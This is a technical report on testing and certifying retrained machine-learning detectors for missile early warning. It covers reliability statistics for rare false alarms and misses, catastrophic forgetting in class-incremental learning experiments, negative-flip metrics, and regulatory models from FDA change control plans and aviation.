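Even a perfect trial provides little evidence about rare errors. If false alarms occur at random at an average rate of r a year, the chance of having none in T years is e^(−rT). That chance falls to 5 percent when rT is about 3. After T years without a false alarm, testers can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3/T a year.

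| Length of trial with no false alarm | The true rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 2 months, as long as GEO-1's first trial | 18 a year |
| 1 year | 3 a year |
| 5 years and 2 months, as at Lekhtusi | 1 every 21 months |
| 30 years | 1 every 10 years |

Showing that a detector averages fewer than one false alarm in ten years would thus take 30 years without a false alarm. If one occurred, the trial would have to last about 47 years. Many good detectors would fail the 30-year test. A detector that averages one false alarm a century would have a 26 percent chance of producing at least one in that time.

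The same arithmetic applies to missed launches, counted per launch instead of per year. With no miss in N launches, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 3/N. Russia said its early-warning radars detected fifty ballistic missile launches in 2017, according to StrategyPage (2018), a military news site. A new detector that caught all fifty could still miss up to 6 percent of launches. At that pace, collecting the 300 launches needed for a bound of 1 percent would take six years.

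New missiles are the hardest case because an adversary may test one only a few times before fielding it. The 3/N shortcut is inaccurate for so few launches, but the exact calculation is simple. A detector that misses 45 percent of launches still has a 5 percent chance of catching five in a row, since 0.55 to the fifth power is about 0.05. Five successful detections therefore show only that the miss rate is probably below 45 percent.

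*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes this problem for aircraft software that is allowed to fail in only one of a billion ten-hour flights. Testing one copy until it first failed would take more than a million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

One false alarm in ten years is about one in 88,000 hours, which Butler and Finelli would class as only moderate reliability. Running extra copies of a missile detector would not shorten the trial, because they would all receive the same data from the same satellites, unlike aircraft, which each fly in different conditions.

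Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result with a different method. If a program has run for T years without failing, someone with no prior opinion of it should believe that it has a T/(T + t) chance of running for another t years without failing. That gives it an even chance of lasting as long again. After a two-month trial with no false alarms, the same person should give the new detector a 14 percent chance of getting through the following year without one.

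Retraining makes the problem worse because each new version starts with no record of its own. If the Space Force replaced its detector every year, no version would have more than a year of live use, so testers could never rule out a rate of three false alarms a year using that evidence alone. They would have to rely partly on the record of earlier versions.

### Carrying evidence over from the old version

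IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems, accepts a record of past use only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao consider this too strict, since small changes rarely make a system much less reliable (*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, 2021). The old record is still relevant, but it is hard to calculate how much it should count.

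Counting the certified version's full record as evidence for the new version would be a mistake. Suppose the certified version has given one false alarm in 20 years, or 0.05 a year, and testers credit those years to the new version. After one clean year of shadow running, the estimate would be one in 21 years, or 0.048 a year. The new version's own performance would barely affect the estimate. Almost all the confidence would come from assuming that the two versions are alike, which the trial should be checking.

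Testers could instead look at how well earlier retrainings turned out. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, Littlewood and Strigini say that someone with no prior opinion should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten good retrainings, the eleventh would have a 92 percent chance of being good, but the remaining 8 percent chance of certifying a bad detector is far too high for strategic warning. Littlewood and Strigini also warn that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do.

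Testers can also state how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old, and then work out the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with that belief. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) does this for systems that respond to occasional demands, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown. A missile launch is a similar demand. In one example, the assessor is 99 percent sure that the old system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, and 90 percent sure that the new one is no worse.

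Before any tests, the worst-case expected failure rate for the new system is 11 percent. It falls to 0.5 percent after ten successful tests and to just over 0.1 percent after 1,000. More tests would barely lower it, because the assessor has no evidence that the old system's failure rate was below 0.1 percent.

Littlewood and colleagues also found that starting from the old system's estimated reliability and updating it with the new test results can be too optimistic, even if the assessor is certain that the new system is at least as good as the old. A very bad system would soon fail its tests, but a partial improvement could make it just good enough to pass. In one example with 10,000 successful tests, this method gives an expected failure rate about 40 percent below the true worst case.

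Such calculations still depend on what the testers assume at the start. Salako and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car whose makers are already 90 percent sure it meets an ambitious safety goal. To be 95 percent confident that the car causes a fatal accident less than once in 100 million miles, they need about 75.5 million miles without a fatal accident. A good record in another city can reduce that distance, sometimes to zero.

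Strangely, an even longer record in the first city can increase it again, because the stated beliefs allow that a car that is extremely safe in one city may be much less safe in the next, and a very long record makes that possibility harder to dismiss. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) continues this work by calculating the worst-case probability, across a collection of starting beliefs, that software will keep running without failure.

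These methods work better for a corrected programming error than for a retrained detector. If an engineer fixes one line of code, testers may reasonably be 90 percent sure that the program is no worse. For a retrained detector, they would need a separate claim for each important missile type. They could use the old version's record for types on which the two versions agreed throughout the trial, and demand new evidence for the rest.

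### Getting more evidence without waiting

With 100 computers, each working at normal speed, testers could replay ten years of archived recordings through a new detector in 37 days. Butler and Finelli calculated that fast replay helps most with systems that receive few inputs. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing to show that it met their aircraft standard, but one with a single input a month would need only 16 days.

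Replaying recordings is an appealing way to test a detector because launches are rare, but the number of different recordings limits what testers can learn. A detector gives the same answer every time it processes the same recording, so repeating the test adds nothing, however many computers testers have.

The archive is also short. GEO-1 was launched in 2011, so by the end of 2026 the SBIRS geostationary satellites will have collected less than 16 years of data. Even if a detector processed all of it without a false alarm, the upper bound on its false alarm rate would be about one every five years. A recording used for training doesn't count as an independent test, so engineers have to choose whether to use each one to improve the detector or to test it.

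Similar launches also provide less evidence than the same number of varied ones, a problem that *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines. Suppose an archive's 300 launches come from 30 series of ten nearly identical tests. If a detector always catches or misses a whole series, testers have only 30 independent results. With no misses, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 10 percent rather than 1 percent.

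Engineers can add simulated launches to the live data that the shadow version receives. This is safer than adding them to the operational system's data because the shadow version cannot send out a warning. NORAD learned the danger of testing on the operational system before it built its off-site test facility. The simulated missile also appears against current clouds and sensor noise, which an old recording cannot provide. But 3,000 successful detections would show only that the detector rarely misses the simulated plume, which may differ from a real one.

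Test flights and space launches are real launches that testers often know about in advance. With a list of launch times, testers can find launches that both versions missed. SI 534-16 sorts domestic and cooperative launches by how likely the sensors are to detect them and whether they could trigger a report. One category covers small research rockets that the sensors might detect but are not expected to, which could be a useful test of dim targets. Large space rockets are less useful because even a poor detector should detect them.

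Testers can learn more from a small number of launches by making the test deliberately difficult. If a detector misses 1 percent of bright launches and 10 percent of dim ones, and 5 percent of launches in service are dim, it misses 1.45 percent overall. In a test where half the launches are dim, it misses 5.5 percent. Salako and colleagues show how success in such a test can support a claim about easier conditions. For a detector, this works only if the testers know which launches are hard to detect, and a new missile may be hard to detect for a reason nobody has thought of.

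### The attack that no trial includes

No trial can include a real mass attack. Yet Podvig describes detecting one as the primary mission of Russia's early-warning system, and it is the event American leaders most need strategic warning of. Almost every launch in a trial would be a test, a space mission or a shorter-range missile used in a regional war. Catching 3,000 of these would not show that a detector can handle hundreds of long-range missiles launched within a few minutes.

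Some faults would appear only under that load. If a programmer had limited the software to 200 tracks at once, it might work for years and then drop every missile after the 200th. Plumes from neighbouring silos might merge, so that the detector counted several missiles as one. A learned detector might treat a hundred simultaneous launches as a sensor fault if every such burst in its training data had been a sensor fault. During an attack, nuclear explosions and jamming could also change what the satellites detect.

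Engineers can simulate all of this, and overload tests should catch simple limits on the number of tracks. The detector's accuracy during a mass attack is harder to test, because nobody has a recording of one to compare with the simulation. Commanders should therefore treat a good trial record as evidence only about false alarms and isolated launches, and ask for separate tests that simulate a large attack.

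### Starting with theatre warning

Once a new version has done well in shadow running, it could enter service first in theatre warning, where commanders tolerate more false reports. Theatre warning also provides far more launches than strategic warning. At six missiles a shift, the low end for a quiet shift at Buckley, testers would have 300 launches after 50 shifts. A regional war may produce hundreds of launches in a day, though many would involve the same few types of missile.

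The release could proceed in four stages:

| Stage | Who uses the new version's reports | What testers can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Nobody outside the test team | How it differs from the certified baseline |
| One theatre | Commanders in one region | How crews respond to its reports |
| All theatres | Commanders in every region | How it handles other missiles, climates and backgrounds |
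| Strategic warning | NORAD and national leaders | How it performs in its most important role |

In 2011 the Army had mobile theatre stations in Germany, Qatar, South Korea and Japan, and a fifth set of equipment in Colorado Springs for training. Each could process satellite data locally, so engineers could have updated one station without changing the others. The satellites these stations relied on are no longer in service, but engineers could do the same with any local station that can run its own software.

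Theatre warning still protects lives, and a new version that missed a Scud could lead to as many deaths as the failure at Dhahran. During the first theatre stage, the system could therefore send a report whenever either version detected a launch. It would then detect every missile that the old version would have detected, but it would also send more false reports.

Engineers could make the theatre results more relevant to strategic warning by saving the detector's score for every event and checking which reports would have passed the higher strategic threshold. This would show how often short-range missiles and harmless heat sources produced high scores, but little about long-range missiles, which burn longer.

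The main objection to this plan is that theatre and strategic warning are not fully separate. They share satellites, the control station at Buckley and some of the people who interpret reports. The Missile Warning Center hears about a theatre launch on the same voice conference as the theatre commanders and has to decide whether the report is real. An error in the new version's output could therefore reach strategic decision-makers long before that version was certified for strategic warning.

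Hayes worries about this connection even without new software. In the 1980s, experts took some comfort from the loose links between regional commands, which might have stopped an error in one region from spreading. Hayes argues that today's more centralised system could pass on and amplify a regional event within seconds.

The first theatre should be one where no nuclear-armed adversary is likely to be involved, even if other regions would provide more useful data. In the Gulf War, troops dealt with at least 60 false Scud warnings without any known nuclear alert, which suggests that the danger is manageable. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and a false report of a launch from North Korea or Russia would be much harder to treat as a local matter.

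Engineers could reduce the remaining risk by marking every report from the new version as provisional and keeping those reports out of the software that assesses attacks on North America. The Missile Warning Center would still hear the voice reports, so its staff would need to know which version produced each one and see the certified baseline's result beside it. If the system can't keep the new version's reports separate, using that version in a theatre would expose strategic warning to its mistakes, so it should have to meet the strategic standard first.

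## Experiments in adding new target classes to a trained model

How much a retrained detector differs from the certified baseline depends partly on how engineers retrain it. The most thorough way to add a new missile is to retrain the detector from scratch on every recording, old and new. The new detector might treat any launch differently, so testers have to recheck everything. Engineers could instead train the existing detector on the new missile alone, but this usually makes it much worse at recognising the old ones, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Class-incremental learning aims to teach a trained classifier new classes without losing accuracy on the old ones.

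There appears to be no public experiment of this kind on ballistic missiles. The closest ones use radar echoes from ships and aircraft, radar images of vehicles, radar signals, and thermal video of drones.

### Why training on new classes erases old ones

Suppose a classifier distinguishes an old missile from a new one by brightness and burn time. It multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds the results. A positive score means the old missile and a negative score means the new one. Both missiles have a burn time of 2, but the old one has a brightness of 2 and the new one has a brightness of 1. Both weights start at 0.5. The classifier correctly identifies the old missile, which scores 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, but misclassifies the new one, which scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5.

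Engineers now train the classifier on the new missile alone, aiming for a score of −1. The usual training method changes each weight in proportion to the measurement it multiplies, so the weight for burn time moves twice as far as the weight for brightness. Training ends with a weight of 0 for brightness and −0.5 for burn time. The new missile then scores 0 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −1. But the old missile also scores −1 (0 × 2 − 0.5 × 2), so the classifier now labels both missiles as new.

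Weights of 2 and −1.5 would have classified both missiles correctly, with scores of 1 and −1. Training did not find these weights because the data did not include the old missile. A neural network can lose its ability to classify old targets in the same way, although its classes share millions of weights instead of two.

Nguyen, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection*, measured this effect in a detector that finds drones in thermal infrared video. They trained it on three collections of video in turn. The third contained almost only tiny and small drones, and no large ones. They scored the detector from 0 to 1 on how well it found drones without false detections. On the first collection, it scored 0.67 after the first round of training, 0.64 after the second and 0.07 after the third. Its score on large drones fell to zero.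 Even so, its best score on the third collection was only 0.08.

The weights changed less in the third round than in the second, although the detector forgot far more. The similarity between the weights before and after training was 0.987 in the third round and 0.935 in the second, where 1 means no change in direction. A small change in the weights would therefore not be a safe reason for a configuration control board to waive tests.

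### Four ways to limit forgetting

In replay, engineers mix stored examples of the old classes into the new training data. In the example above, including examples of the old missile would have led training towards weights that classify both missiles correctly. Replay is simple, but it requires old recordings, and the detector may still forget whatever the stored sample leaves out. According to *Autoencoder-Based Hybrid Replay for Class-Incremental Learning* (2025), iCaRL, a well-known early method from 2017, combines replay with distillation (described below) and assigns each target to the class whose average it most resembles. Other methods generate artificial examples of the old classes instead of storing recordings.

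A second approach penalises changes to the weights that matter most for the old classes. The best-known version is elastic weight consolidation, introduced by Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2016) in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. Training minimises this quantity:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + λ Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_new is the error on the new examples, θᵢ is a weight, and θᵢ* is its value in the old version. Fᵢ estimates how strongly the old version's predictions depend on that weight, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs on the more important weights.

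The two-missile example shows that λ may have to fall within a narrow range for the classifier to get both missiles right. Suppose both weights have an importance of 1, and L_new is the square of the gap between the new missile's score and −1. If λ is 3, the weights settle at 0.1875 and −0.125. The old missile then scores 0.125 and the new one −0.0625, so the classifier narrowly gets both right. If λ is below 2.5, it forgets the old missile, and if λ is above 3.33, it never learns the new one.

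Distillation is meant to preserve the old version's outputs instead of its weights. Engineers keep a frozen copy of the old version, called the teacher, and run it on the training data beside the new version. Suppose the teacher gives a track a 70 percent chance of being missile type A, 25 percent for B and 5 percent for C. If the new version's percentages among those three types are 40, 50 and 10, training adds a penalty. The penalty is usually Σ p log(p/q), where p is the teacher's probability and q is the new version's. It is 0.18 in this example and would be zero if the two versions agreed.

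Distillation can work without any old recordings, but the teacher's outputs then come only from the new recordings. If these all show dim launches, the outputs may contain little information about how the teacher responds to bright launches.

The fourth approach freezes most of the network and adds new parts. The early layers of a classifier, called the feature extractor, turn the raw signal into useful measurements, or features, and the last layer turns these into a score for each class. Engineers can keep the feature extractor unchanged and train only a new output for the new missile. They can also add an adapter, a small set of layers that corrects the features. But if the feature extractor discards a detail that distinguishes the new missile, a new output cannot recover it.

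### Results on radar targets

In *P-SER*, Wang, Zhao and Wang (2026) tested the fourth approach on high-resolution range profiles, which show how strongly a target reflects radar waves at each distance from the radar. The simulated targets were seven types of ship and three groups of reflectors. The reflectors' echoes resemble those of ships, so they are roughly analogous to missile decoys. The classifier started with two types of ship and learned the other eight classes one at a time. It kept only two short summaries of each class, not the old profiles.

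After the eighth update, P-SER identified 81.4 percent of test profiles correctly across all ten classes. The best other method, which stored 100 examples of each old class, reached 77.6 percent, and iCaRL, which stored 150, reached 43.3 percent. On real measurements of five ship types and one reflector group, added one at a time after the first two, P-SER scored 76.9 percent, about one point more than the best other method. The comparison favours P-SER somewhat, because it also used information about the radar's calibration and pointing direction that the other methods did not have.

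P-SER did worse when the new classes were spread over more updates. On the simulated data, it reached 88.7 percent when it learned the eight new classes in two batches of four, 84.1 percent in four batches of two, and 81.4 percent one at a time. This is a drawback for a programme such as FORGE, which plans frequent releases. Retraining from scratch on all the data each time would avoid this build-up of errors from one update to the next.

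Wang and colleagues do not give a result for full retraining. P-SER's accuracy fell from 96.3 percent with two classes to 81.4 percent with ten, but some of that fall would have happened even with full retraining, because choosing among ten classes is harder than choosing between two.

In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos (2026) compared incremental learning with training on all the data. They taught a classifier 54 radar waveforms, the signals that radars transmit, in ten groups of five or six. The study compared 15 methods under the same conditions, although classifying waveforms is a different task from recognising a target by its echo. Methods that stored examples could keep 5,120 in total, about 95 per waveform and roughly 1 percent of the training data.

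They measured performance with an F1 score, which is high only if the classifier finds most examples of a class and rarely gives its label to others. With five passes through each group's data, the final scores were:

| Method | F1 score on all 54 waveforms |
|---|---|
| No protection against forgetting | 0.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.9% |
| Distillation without stored examples | 8.3% |
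| iCaRL | 28.8% |
| Plain replay | 40.5% |
| Best combination of replay and other techniques | 48.2% |
| Training on all the data so far | 72.5% |

The best incremental method fell 24 points short of training on all the data. In tests with a single pass through the data, more than tripling the store raised the best method's score only from 41 to 43 percent, while training on everything scored 70 percent. Noise was not the main cause of the gap either. The leading incremental methods did worse when the signal was ten times as strong as the noise than full training did when it was a tenth as strong.

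Elastic weight consolidation gave no protection in this test, although it has worked elsewhere. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the original research on handwritten digits and found that the method significantly reduced forgetting. But their benchmarks scrambled or rotated images of the same ten digits, so the classifier never had to add a class. The method also helped in the radar study when the classifier was given each signal's group and had to choose only within that group, scoring 59 percent compared with 25 percent without protection.

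When the model had to choose among all 54 waveforms, training on the newest group raised the scores of that group's waveforms, even for signals from older groups. The penalty could not prevent this because it only limited changes to old weights, and the training data contained no old signals to show that the new labels were wrong for them. A missile warning detector would have the same problem because its input would not specify whether a launch belongs to the old group or the new one.

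Freezing a feature extractor can't fully prevent forgetting. *Multi-Center Prototype Feature Distribution Reconstruction for Class-Incremental SAR Target Recognition* (2026) froze one after training it on radar images of four types of military vehicle, then added six more types one at a time. The method stored ten typical sets of features for each class and generated artificial examples around them to retrain the final layer. Its accuracy averaged 89.7 percent over the sequence, but accuracy on the first four vehicles fell by 19.8 percentage points.

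When the researchers trained the same system on ten vehicles and then added seven categories of aircraft, it lost only 5.8 points on the vehicles. Aircraft look less like the vehicles than another vehicle does, which may have made them easier to tell apart. Training on ten vehicles instead of four may also have given the classifier more useful features. If similarity is the main reason, a modified version of an existing missile would be harder to add safely than a new design.

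Results on vehicle images can also overstate how close the problem is to being solved. *IncSAR* (2024) reports an average accuracy of 99.4 percent and a drop of only 0.8 points when adding vehicles two at a time. In the vehicle experiment with the frozen extractor, the radar viewed the training targets from 17 degrees and the test targets from 15 degrees. The views of two satellites watching a launch through different weather would differ much more.

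Missile data would differ in other ways. Wang and colleagues had at least 3,240 training profiles of every class, far more than engineers are likely to have of a new missile. They also list a single length and width for each type of ship, so their data may include only one ship of each type. A ship keeps its shape, but a missile's plume changes as the missile climbs and drops its stages. Even *类别数据流和特征空间双分离的类增量学习算法*, a Chinese paper on range profiles of aircraft, had to combine observed data with simulations.

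The percentages from these experiments therefore cannot predict how well a missile detector would do. The finding that replay beats weight penalties is more likely to hold for missiles, because the reason penalties fail has little to do with the type of target.

### Why average accuracy is not enough

Average accuracy across all stages of a test can overstate the accuracy of the final version, the only one a warning crew would use. P-SER averaged 88.1 percent over the eight-update test, almost seven points higher than its final accuracy, because the average included the early stages with only a few classes.

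An average score over all targets can also hide that a model has stopped detecting one kind. Large drones made up less than 4 percent of the frames in the first collection used by Nguyen and colleagues, so a detector could stop finding any of them with little effect on its overall score.

Testers also need to compare the old and new versions case by case. A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose the certified baseline correctly classifies 950 of 1,000 recorded launches, and engineers offer two replacements that also get 950 right:

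| Result on 1,000 launches | Replacement A | Replacement B |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new versions both right | 950 | 900 |
| Old right, new wrong (negative flip) | 0 | 50 |
| Old wrong, new right | 0 | 50 |
| Both wrong | 50 | 0 |

Both replacements are 95 percent accurate. Replacement A makes the same mistakes as the baseline, while replacement B fixes all of those and makes 50 new ones. If all 50 involve a single missile that appears in 60 of the recordings, replacement B gets that missile wrong five times out of six, and testers who compared only overall accuracy would not notice.

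*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the number of negative flips divided by the number of cases, which is 5 percent for replacement B. This rate cannot exceed the new version's error rate, so a very accurate version will have a low flip rate even if all its errors are new. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) therefore also divides the flip rate by the error rate. For replacement B the result is 100 percent, which means the old version would have avoided all of B's errors.

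A more accurate version can cause negative flips too. If a replacement corrected all 50 of the baseline's mistakes but made 30 new ones, its accuracy would rise from 95 to 97 percent. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) explains that such flips are common because ordinary training reduces total error without protecting any particular case.

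### Reducing negative flips

The radar experiments report accuracy, not negative flips, but the minimum number of flips can be calculated from the drop in accuracy. If accuracy on a fixed set of cases falls by 20 percentage points, at least 20 percent of those cases flipped from right to wrong. The share is higher if the new version also corrected some old mistakes.

By this reasoning, the vehicle classifier that stored ten sets of features per class had a negative flip rate of at least 19.8 percent on the first four vehicles. A simpler method that stored one average per class lost 24.7 points, so its rate was at least 24.7 percent. Storing more detail about the old classes probably reduced the flips, but even the better method was far too unreliable for missile warning.

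A variant of distillation called focal distillation can target flips more directly. Engineers give extra weight to the training examples that the old version classified correctly, so that training penalises the new version most for changing those answers. They should not give the same weight to examples the old version got wrong, since that would teach the new version to repeat the mistakes. Focal distillation protects only cases similar to the training examples, so testers would still have to count flips on recordings left out of the training data.

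Engineers could also train several candidates and choose the one with the fewest flips, provided that testers then checked the winner on new recordings.

Another option is to restrict which answers an update can change. P-SER includes an extra check that runs only if the two most likely answers are a ship and a reflector group and their probabilities differ by less than 0.15. The check uses the strongest echoes to adjust those two scores. It raised the complete system's accuracy from 74.5 to 81.4 percent without changing any of the network's weights.

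Even this limited change caused some negative flips. In a version of the system without adapters, adding the check after the second update lowered accuracy from 87.2 to 85.8 percent, so at least about 1.4 percent of the test cases flipped from right to wrong. But testers could list every recording on which the check had operated and examine each one. They would not need to search for flips elsewhere if they had confirmed that the rule for triggering the check worked correctly.

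### Which method might need the least retesting

Full retraining is usually more accurate than class-incremental learning, so the main reason to use an incremental method for missile warning would be to reduce testing. Researchers usually justify these methods by saying that old data are unavailable or that full retraining takes too much computing, but neither is likely to be a serious problem here. Launches are rare enough for a programme to keep all its recordings, unless a contractor owns them, and even a few days of computing would be short compared with the nine months it took to test and accept Block 20 of the SBIRS ground software.

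None of these experiments measured how much testing each method would save, so the comparison below is inferred from the parts of the detector that each method changes.

| Method | What can change | Likely retesting |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining or replay | Every weight | Everything |
| Weight penalties | Every weight, though important ones should move less | Everything |
| Distillation | Every weight, though outputs should stay similar | Everything, with negative flips as a guide to problem areas |
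| Frozen feature extractor with new parts | The new parts and any shared final layer | Possibly less, if the new parts cannot alter old answers |

Freezing the feature extractor changes the certified version least. Each P-SER adapter reduces 512 features to 32 numbers and then expands them back to 512, which takes 2 × 512 × 32 = 32,768 weights. A typical update changes or adds about 0.3 percent of the model's roughly 12 million weights. A bit-for-bit comparison could confirm that the rest had stayed the same.

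P-SER applies its new adapter to every target, including the old classes, and adjusts how much each earlier adapter contributes. The scores for an old ship can therefore change even if the weights originally used to recognise it are frozen. Wang and colleagues found that, on the measured data, the classifier often mistook ships it had learned early for classes it had learned later. Testers would still have to recheck every type of missile if a missile detector were built this way.

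Many networks keep running averages of their inputs, which they use to adjust the signal and which update automatically during training. Engineers must freeze these averages as well as the trained weights. Otherwise, training on new recordings could still alter how the detector treats missiles it has already learned. Nguyen and colleagues found that the averages changed more than the trained weights in the round that caused the worst forgetting.

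The design with the best chance of reducing retesting would keep the certified detector unchanged and run a separate detector for the new missile beside it. The system would send every report from the certified detector with its original label, and the new detector could only add reports of launches that the certified one had missed. An update could then cause no negative flips on launches the certified version already detected, as long as neither program could slow down or otherwise interfere with the other.

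Testers would still have to check the additional detector, the software that combines the reports, and the speed of the whole system. They would need long recordings that contain no launches, because the additional detector could report heat sources that the certified version correctly ignores. But they might not have to repeat the full set of tests on every old missile.

This design can't correct the certified detector's wrong labels. If that detector labeled the new missile as an old one, the label would remain, because the additional detector could only label objects that the certified detector had left unlabeled. If engineers let the additional detector override existing labels, it might also change correct labels on old missiles, and testers would have to check for negative flips again.

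False reports would also add up. If each additional detector sent the crew two false reports a month, five would send ten, assuming they reported different heat sources. At some point, engineers would do better to retrain a single detector on all the recordings and submit it for full certification. The additional detectors could cover new missiles while testers examined the replacement.

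## Pre-approved changes in medical devices and frozen models in aviation

A warning programme that added a detector for each new missile would still need approval for every addition. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some updates to medical devices before the manufacturer makes them. The manufacturer writes a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release those changes without applying again. Aviation regulators have started more cautiously, with frozen models, whose parameters stay the same until the next approved version.

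### How a change plan works

FDA reviewers traditionally assessed a device at one point in time and expected it to stay largely unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). In 2019, the agency proposed change plans for software that manufacturers expect to keep improving. Congress gave the plans a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section lets manufacturers make changes that follow an authorised plan without submitting a new application.

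In December 2024, the FDA issued its final guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). It issued a new version on 18 August 2025, according to *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025). The FDA's summary of the 2025 version describes the same three parts: the planned changes, the method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their effects.

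Under the 2024 guidance, the list of planned changes should be short, and each change should be specific enough to test. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device and whether updates will install automatically. A change must keep the device within its intended use. For example, a company might plan to retrain a skin cancer detector on more photographs, but it could not use the plan to turn the detector into a test for eczema.

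The second part, the modification protocol, covers data, retraining, testing and release. Developers should have no access to the test data, which should generally come from different hospitals than the training data. The manufacturer should compare each new version with both the original device and the version it would replace, which helps reveal a gradual decline in performance.

If a version misses the pass marks set in advance, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out. It may repeat the test if it finds that the failure had nothing to do with the plan. That is reasonable if a test computer broke down, but a manufacturer could abuse the exception by retesting a bad version until it passed. For missile warning, an independent organisation should decide whether a retest is justified.

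In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and considers how the changes affect each other and what their combined effect would be.

The guidance is not binding, but the limits of an authorised plan have legal force. A manufacturer that makes a significant change outside the plan generally can't legally sell the device without a new authorisation. Changing the plan usually requires a new review too. Many companies get a new device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a change plan, Section 515C limits drift by requiring them to compare theirs with the version that the FDA reviewed, not one that the manufacturer has since updated on its own.

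### One device and its first published update

Fibresolve, made by the Californian company IMVARIA, analyses CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs. Its output is either "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive". IMVARIA applied for authorisation in June 2022 and received it in 2024, without a change plan. It later applied to add one, which the FDA cleared on 7 November 2025 (FDA clearance letter, 2025).

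The plan allows three kinds of change: a new model architecture, new training data, and extra inputs such as the patient's age, sex and lung function. The public summary lists the same risk for all three, which is that the software could become less accurate or lose its ability to work on varied patients. For each change, IMVARIA must compare the new version with the previous one, using the statistical standards of the original approval. The summary gives no numerical limits.

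Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, describe an update that IMVARIA developed under the plan. The company's chief executive is one of the authors. Version 2 combines the original network with a new one that also uses age, sex and the amount of air a patient can forcefully breathe out. The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients. These counts follow from their percentages:

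| Correct answers | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease, out of 83 | 34 | 37 |
| Patients without it, out of 217 | 188 | 191 |

The versions gave different answers for ten patients. Version 2 was right six more times overall, so eight of the differences were improvements and two were negative flips, from right to wrong. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 11 percent of the time, so the improvement may be due to chance.

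Version 2 had to meet the accuracy standards set for the original device, which required correct results for more than 30 percent of patients with the disease and more than 80 percent of those without it. Testing also had to rule out a loss of ten percentage points from version 1 in either group. With a similar margin and a low minimum standard, a missile detector that caught 90 percent of launches could replace one that caught 98 percent, if there were enough test launches.

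The test scans were also old, dating from 2005 to 2018, and IMVARIA had already used the same patients to validate version 1. In FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, the agency's review of version 1, reviewers warned that the results might not apply to modern scanners. They required the company to collect newer data after the device went on sale. But the published test of version 2 reused the old scans, so it could not show whether either version works well on modern scanners.

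A sealed test set can become outdated, as a detector can. In missile warning, testers could use recordings of old launches to check whether an update had damaged the detector's existing abilities, but they would need new recordings to find out whether it could detect a new missile.

Fibresolve used version 1 for the 29 of the 300 patients who had no breathing measurement. A similar fallback would be useful in missile warning, where a system could return to an older detector if the new one depended on data from a satellite that had failed.

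### Why few manufacturers use the plans

Patryk Dabek of Washington University in St. Louis and colleagues found that 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4 percent) had a change plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). They checked each plan for four elements: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way to notify users. About 31 of the 43 plans reported all four. The study did not count the updates that manufacturers released under the plans.

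Dabek and colleagues called the low use a missed opportunity and could not identify what was holding manufacturers back. One likely obstacle is having to foresee changes. The European Union may soon allow similar plans for medical devices. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* objects that developers of innovative AI often cannot anticipate their changes when they apply. The EU's AI Act already exempts some changes that a company defines in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law does not specify how detailed the definition must be.

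Manufacturers may also feel little pressure to retrain their models. According to *AEGIS*, which proposes a system for managing updates to medical AI, the FDA's database of harmful incidents cannot capture a gradual decline in accuracy because such a decline is not a reportable event. A missile detector's accuracy can also decline gradually without being noticed.

### Frozen models in aviation

European and US aviation regulators are beginning with models that developers train offline and freeze before approval, so the aircraft carries exactly the model that the regulator assessed. The Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety calls this "learned" AI and distinguishes it from "learning" AI, which continues to change in service.

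Europe's rules for AI in aviation are unfinished. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which cover systems that assist people or work with them. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the specifications are meant to encourage "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that the agency was still moving toward those requirements in September 2026.

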